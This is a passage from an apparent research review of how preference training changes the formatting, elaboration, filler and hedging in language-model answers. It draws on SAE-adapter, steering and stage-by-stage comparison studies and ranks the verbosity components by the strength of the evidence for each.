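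The training method also affects how much formatting increases. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, while iterative DPO and PPO keep collecting new answers from the model as it changes, so a habit that earns reward can grow stronger as training continues. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on a version of Llama-3-8B that used less formatting, and both iterative DPO and PPO ended with more bold type and lists than ordinary DPO. One round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. The reward model was deliberately biased, so the experiment shows how formatting can grow but not how much it grows in normal training.

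Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, found a broader change in Llama-7B. After PPO, its answers to technical questions and general instructions were more detailed and structured, but also longer and more repetitive. This is evidence about elaboration and formatting, but it is little evidence about restating the user's question, which differs from repetition within an answer.

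Formatting does not always increase. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in Meta's finished assistant. The paper attributes the drop to RLHF, but the comparison covers all of Meta's later training, including supervised fine-tuning. Goodfire's DPO run began from the same base model and increased formatting. The Ling developers added another round of DPO because their models' answers were poorly organized and did not follow formatting instructions well.

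### An adapter that adjusts SAE features

Counting list markers shows what changed in the text. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for the internal features that preference training relies on. They froze two finished assistants, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained only a small adapter at layer 12. The adapter reads the activation x and produces a list v with one number for each feature of an SAE. A positive number strengthens a feature, a negative one weakens it, and most of the numbers are zero. If f is the SAE's own list of feature strengths and D its decoder matrix, the new activation is

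x′ = x + D[ReLU(f + v) − f]

Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter with SimPO on answers to UltraFeedback prompts. They froze everything else, so the loss could fall only through adjustments to SAE features, which already had short descriptions. Another language model sorted the descriptions into groups. The "style" group covers formatting, punctuation and structure, and the "alignment" group covers ethics, safety, honesty and related concepts. The researchers measured each group's share of active features, then switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group at a time.

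| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Style share of active features | 19.4% → 49.5% (+155%) | 11.7% → 41.7% (+256%) |
| Alignment share of active features | 22.8% → 12.9% (−44%) | 19.2% → 8.8% (−54%) |
| Loss without the adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Loss with style adjustments off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Loss with alignment adjustments off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
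| Loss with both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style adjustments removed 58% of the improvement in loss, and switching off the alignment adjustments removed 1%. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that presentation serves as a proxy for quality in preference training.

### How far the style result can be trusted

The changes in share are less dramatic than they look because shares must add up to 100%. When style's share in the 2B model rises from 19.4% to 49.5%, the combined share of all other features falls from 80.6% to 50.5%, a drop of 37%. Crowding out could therefore explain most of the 44% drop in alignment features' share. In the 9B model, it would produce a 34% drop, but the actual drop was 54%. The shares also appear to count features that the adapter weakened along with those it strengthened, so a larger share for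 style need not mean more style in the answer. The loss figures are better evidence because they avoid both problems.

Those figures depend on the labels. One of the researchers classified 300 descriptions per group and model by hand. Agreement with the automatic labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the 9B model, the researcher marked 67 of the 300 descriptions as style, but only 23 of those had the automatic style label. If the sample is typical, about two-thirds of the 9B model's style features were outside the style group, which could explain why switching off the group did less damage in that model.

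The mislabelling also affects a follow-up experiment, in which Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not adjust the style group. The 2B adapter reached a loss of 3.90, achieving 70% of the original improvement. The 9B adapter reached 2.62, or 96%. Because so many style features were mislabelled, the 9B adapter may have used the ones it could still adjust, so its result does not establish that style was convenient but unnecessary.

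The groups match the components of verbosity poorly. The instructions for the style label cover code syntax, capital letters and text length as well as headings and lists. The ten features that the 2B adapter strengthened most include punctuation in code, code comments and mathematical notation, as well as dashes and paragraph openings. The alignment group includes flattery, refusals and statements of a model's limitations, so it could contain features for praise and disclaimers alongside features for violence or power-seeking. The fall in that group therefore does not show whether hedges or safety caveats in particular decreased.

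The preferences came from the reward model ArmoRM, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had tested for formatting bias. When two answers differed only in bold type, it chose the bold version in 98% of pairs. When they differed only in the use of a list, it chose the list version in 50.5%. An adapter trained on ArmoRM's choices might well learn to favour bold type, but another labeller could have produced a different mixture of components.

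The most serious problem is that the adapted models wrote badly. Their win rate on AlpacaEval, a length-adjusted test of general instruction following, fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the 2B model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the 9B model. When asked about Broadway actors, the 2B model ran words together and scattered bold markers among them. This can happen because the loss compares the probabilities of existing answers, so training never requires the model to write one. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a KL penalty, the adapter pushed style features to extreme values.

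The 9B model solved 78% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K when fully trained with ordinary SimPO, but none with the adapter, so the adapter must have lowered the loss at least partly in a different way. The experiment is good evidence that changes to presentation can lower a preference loss. It is much weaker evidence that normal preference training works mainly through style features, and it does not show which kind of formatting would increase.

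### Did style and length come apart?

Style's share rose in both models, but average length fell from 1,565 to 1,095 characters in the 2B model and rose from 1,323 to 1,532 in the 9B model. The answers were not coherent, so this is not useful evidence that a model can become more stylized without becoming longer.

The 2B model's missing spaces could explain much of the 30% drop in length. About one in six characters in ordinary English is a space, so removing every space would shorten a text by about 17%, more than half of the drop. SimPO also removes much of the direct incentive to write more, so the experiment did not test what happens to style and length when training rewards both. Since the style group includes features for text length and brevity, its share could also have risen partly because the adapter was adjusting length.

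The results from the adapters trained without the style group are inconclusive. With these adapters, the 2B model's answers were longer than with the full adapter, at 1,363 characters, but the 9B model's were shorter, at 1,196. The two models also differed in SAE size and in their adapters' penalties on active features. A better test would be to train a model until it wrote more lists but remained coherent, then compare the number of lists in answers of equal length.

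### What separates preferred answers from rejected ones

Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, reached a different conclusion about formatting with the same family of models. Their method steers a model with preference data and leaves its weights unchanged. For each SAE feature j, they calculate the share of an answer's tokens on which the feature is active, ρⱼ(y). They then average the difference between the preferred and rejected answers,

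ρⱼ(y⁺) − ρⱼ(y⁻)

separately for prompts with different features. When the model writes, the method weakens features that are typical of rejected answers to similar prompts.

Wedgwood and colleagues took the 50 features of Gemma-2-9B most typical of preferred answers, the 50 most typical of rejected ones, and 50 random features, and had a language model sort each set into four categories. The results show what preference data would encourage, which may differ from what training produces. They are still a reasonable forecast of training's effects, since Goodfire's comparison of chosen and rejected answers explained 90% of the variation in feature changes under DPO.

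| Category | Typical of rejected answers | Typical of preferred answers | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Conversational habits dominate both lists, and structure is no more common than among random features. This may conflict with Ferrao and colleagues' results partly because they count punctuation and tone as style, while both would mostly fall under discourse or grammar here. The measure also understates formatting, because a bullet marker takes up so few tokens that even a strong preference for lists produces only a small difference in the share of tokens. The preference labels also differed. Wedgwood and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 ratings, in which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found weaker formatting biases than in other collections.

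The feature most typical of rejected answers represents filler phrases that smooth the conversation or ask for clarification, and the third most typical represents polite opening phrases. The five features most typical of preferred answers include ones for short list items and for affirmative openings that lead into an explanation. Training that followed these features would cut some filler while adding lists, which could not happen if verbosity were a single axis. But nobody checked the feature descriptions systematically, and phrases that seek clarification appear among the features typical of both rejected and preferred answers.

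Steering with these features raised Gemma-2-9B's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 4.39 to 5.02 out of 10. On AlpacaEval prompts, the steered Gemma models gave slightly shorter answers than without steering. A model can therefore get closer to what judges prefer without writing more, although the 9B model's AlpacaEval score fell from 21.1 to 20.0.

### Counting words and phrases at each stage

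The most direct way to measure the effect of preference training is to give the same prompts to versions of one model saved after each stage. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, did this for "rather than" and related contrasts. Such phrases can lengthen an answer, and some work like hedges. For example, a writer who says "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" avoids a stronger claim.

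The researchers asked Tülu 3 8B to write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, then revise them after a review. They used versions of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each cell gives the result for 45 papers from 2019, then for 46 from 2026.

| Stage | Words in first draft | "Rather than" per 1,000 words of first draft | Words after revision |
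|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,296 / 1,259 | 0.04 / 0.44 | 1,269 / 1,462 |
| DPO | 1,551 / 1,456 | 0.09 / 0.22 | 1,248 / 1,191 |
| Final model | 1,658 / 1,611 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 1,328 / 1,346 |

DPO lengthened first drafts by 20% and 16%. The prompt asked for about 6,400 words and the longer drafts were closer to that length, so the increase is not evidence of verbosity. Revised papers became shorter after DPO, so the effect on length depended on the task.

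The phrase "rather than" did not become consistently more common. It was rare at every stage, appearing in 3, 6 and 3 of the 45 first drafts based on 2019 papers, so a small effect would be hard to see. Tülu 3's preference data slightly favoured the phrase. At equal length, an answer containing it had 9% higher odds of being preferred. Evidently, a weak preference for a phrase in the data doesn't always lead the model to use it consistently more often.

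Zamaraeva and colleagues also had four reward models score 424 sentences from research papers with and without the "rather than" clause. On average, all four preferred the longer version. Adding a neutral clause of the same length produced between 54% and 70% of the same gain. More than half of the gain therefore came simply from having more text, so training with these reward models would tend to increase elaboration of any kind.

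*Stick to What You Know* (2026) has a better measure of elaboration. It compared public versions of Olmo 3 7B on a test of factual writing and found that the model made more supported claims after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Filler or markup cannot explain this increase in content. The result shows more elaboration but not necessarily more padding, because readers might have wanted the extra facts. The DPO version also refused more often, so some of its answers became less informative while others gained detail.

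### The missing counts of hedges and caveats

There seems to be no published count of hedges or safety caveats in one model before and after preference training. Some of the nearest evidence on hedging comes from *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), which asked models to express their confidence in words. Instruction-tuned models used far more phrases expressing confidence than base models did, but the difference could come from supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training, or from being better at following the request. The phrases also include expressions of certainty, not only hedges.

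*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people used hedging words about 40% more often than assistants in advice meant to persuade someone taking a quiz. After preference training, assistants can evidently write with few hedges when the task calls for confidence, but this comparison doesn't show whether the training made them hedge more or less.

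The preferences described earlier suggest that training should reduce hedges that replace an answer and disclaimers about being an AI, but the "rather than" counts are a reason not to treat this prediction as a result. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving the same prompts to the Olmo 3 versions saved before and after DPO and counting the hedges, caveats and restated questions in the answers.

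### Ranking the components

Formatting has the strongest evidence of an increase, followed by elaboration. The studies don't use a common unit, so they can't show which component grew by the most words. Elaboration could easily add more words than formatting, because one extra paragraph adds more text than many list markers.

| Rank | Component | Usual change | Evidence from the same model before and after training |
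|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formatting | Increase | Strong: more bold type and lists in Llama-3-8B, and more formatting in Goodfire's Llama-3.1-8B, though the recipe matters |
| 2 | Elaboration | Increase | Moderate: more supported claims in Olmo 3 7B and more detailed answers in Llama-7B |
| 3 | Filler | Mixed | Weak: Goodfire found more praise on nonsensical physics questions, but UltraFeedback's preferred answers had fewer polite openings |
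| 4 | Hedging | Unknown | No count found; comparisons with base models and with people are indirect |
| 5 | Safety caveats | Unknown | No count found; Goodfire gives one sample answer that gained disclaimers |
| 6 | Restatement | Unknown | No count found, and no indirect evidence beyond single examples |
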